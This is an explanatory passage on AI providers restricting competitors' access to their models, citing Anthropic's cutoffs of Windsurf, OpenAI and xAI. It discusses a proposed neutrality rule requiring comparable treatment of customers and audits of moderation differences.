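Anthropic has cut off competitors several times. In spring 2025, OpenAI was in talks to buy Windsurf, a start-up whose coding agent ran on Claude by default. Soon after newspapers reported a deal, Anthropic gave Windsurf less than a week's notice that it would lose its direct access to several Claude models. Some of Windsurf's users left for competing products. In August, Anthropic cut off OpenAI, which had been comparing Claude with its own models. In January 2026, Anthropic blocked the AI company xAI, which was using Claude through the coding tool Cursor, an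 Anthropic customer. Ramzanali and Rajan call this block an abuse of Anthropic's role as gatekeeper.

These cases show that providers exclude rivals, but not that they disguise it as safety. An Anthropic spokesperson said the Windsurf decision was meant to reserve scarce computing capacity for lasting partnerships. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said more bluntly that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI." OpenAI never completed its purchase of Windsurf, and Windsurf's default model was later based on Claude again, which fits Kaplan's explanation.

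Anthropic's classifier for frontier model development is the stronger evidence of mixed motives, because the company justified it on both commercial and safety grounds. Both reasons could be sincere. A business that would profit from a safety rule may also be right about the danger, so motive alone doesn't determine whether the rule is justified.

Providers can also reply that companies rarely have to supply their competitors. Brookings acknowledges that this is generally true under US law, even when the supplier has a monopoly. A builder that loses access to Claude can usually turn to GPT, Gemini or an open-weight model, which limits the damage. But Brookings reads Anthropic's ban on building competitors as broad enough to cover competing applications as well as models. A builder could run out of good alternatives if all three large providers excluded their rivals.

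Ramzanali and Rajan propose a neutrality rule that would bar a provider from unreasonably favouring some customers over others in similar circumstances. It would cover access, speed, price and quality, and would also apply to the provider's own products. Anthropic could still give a vetted security team fewer refusals than the general public, because their circumstances differ, but it would need a good reason to give its own coding agent fewer refusals than the five-person firm's agent.

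The rule would make exceptions for illegal activity and for misuse that creates fraud or security risks. A provider could try to use these exceptions to exclude a rival, so someone would have to compare how its safeguards treat similar requests from different products. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Standards*, found systematic differences in moderation between the APIs and web interfaces of the same models. Such differences can have innocent causes, such as a provider expecting builders to add their own filters. To distinguish these from favouritism, an auditor would need records of blocked requests from the provider's own products and from its competitors'. Ramzanali and Rajan include transparency requirements in their draft law, but Brookings judged in March 2026 that Congress was unlikely to act.
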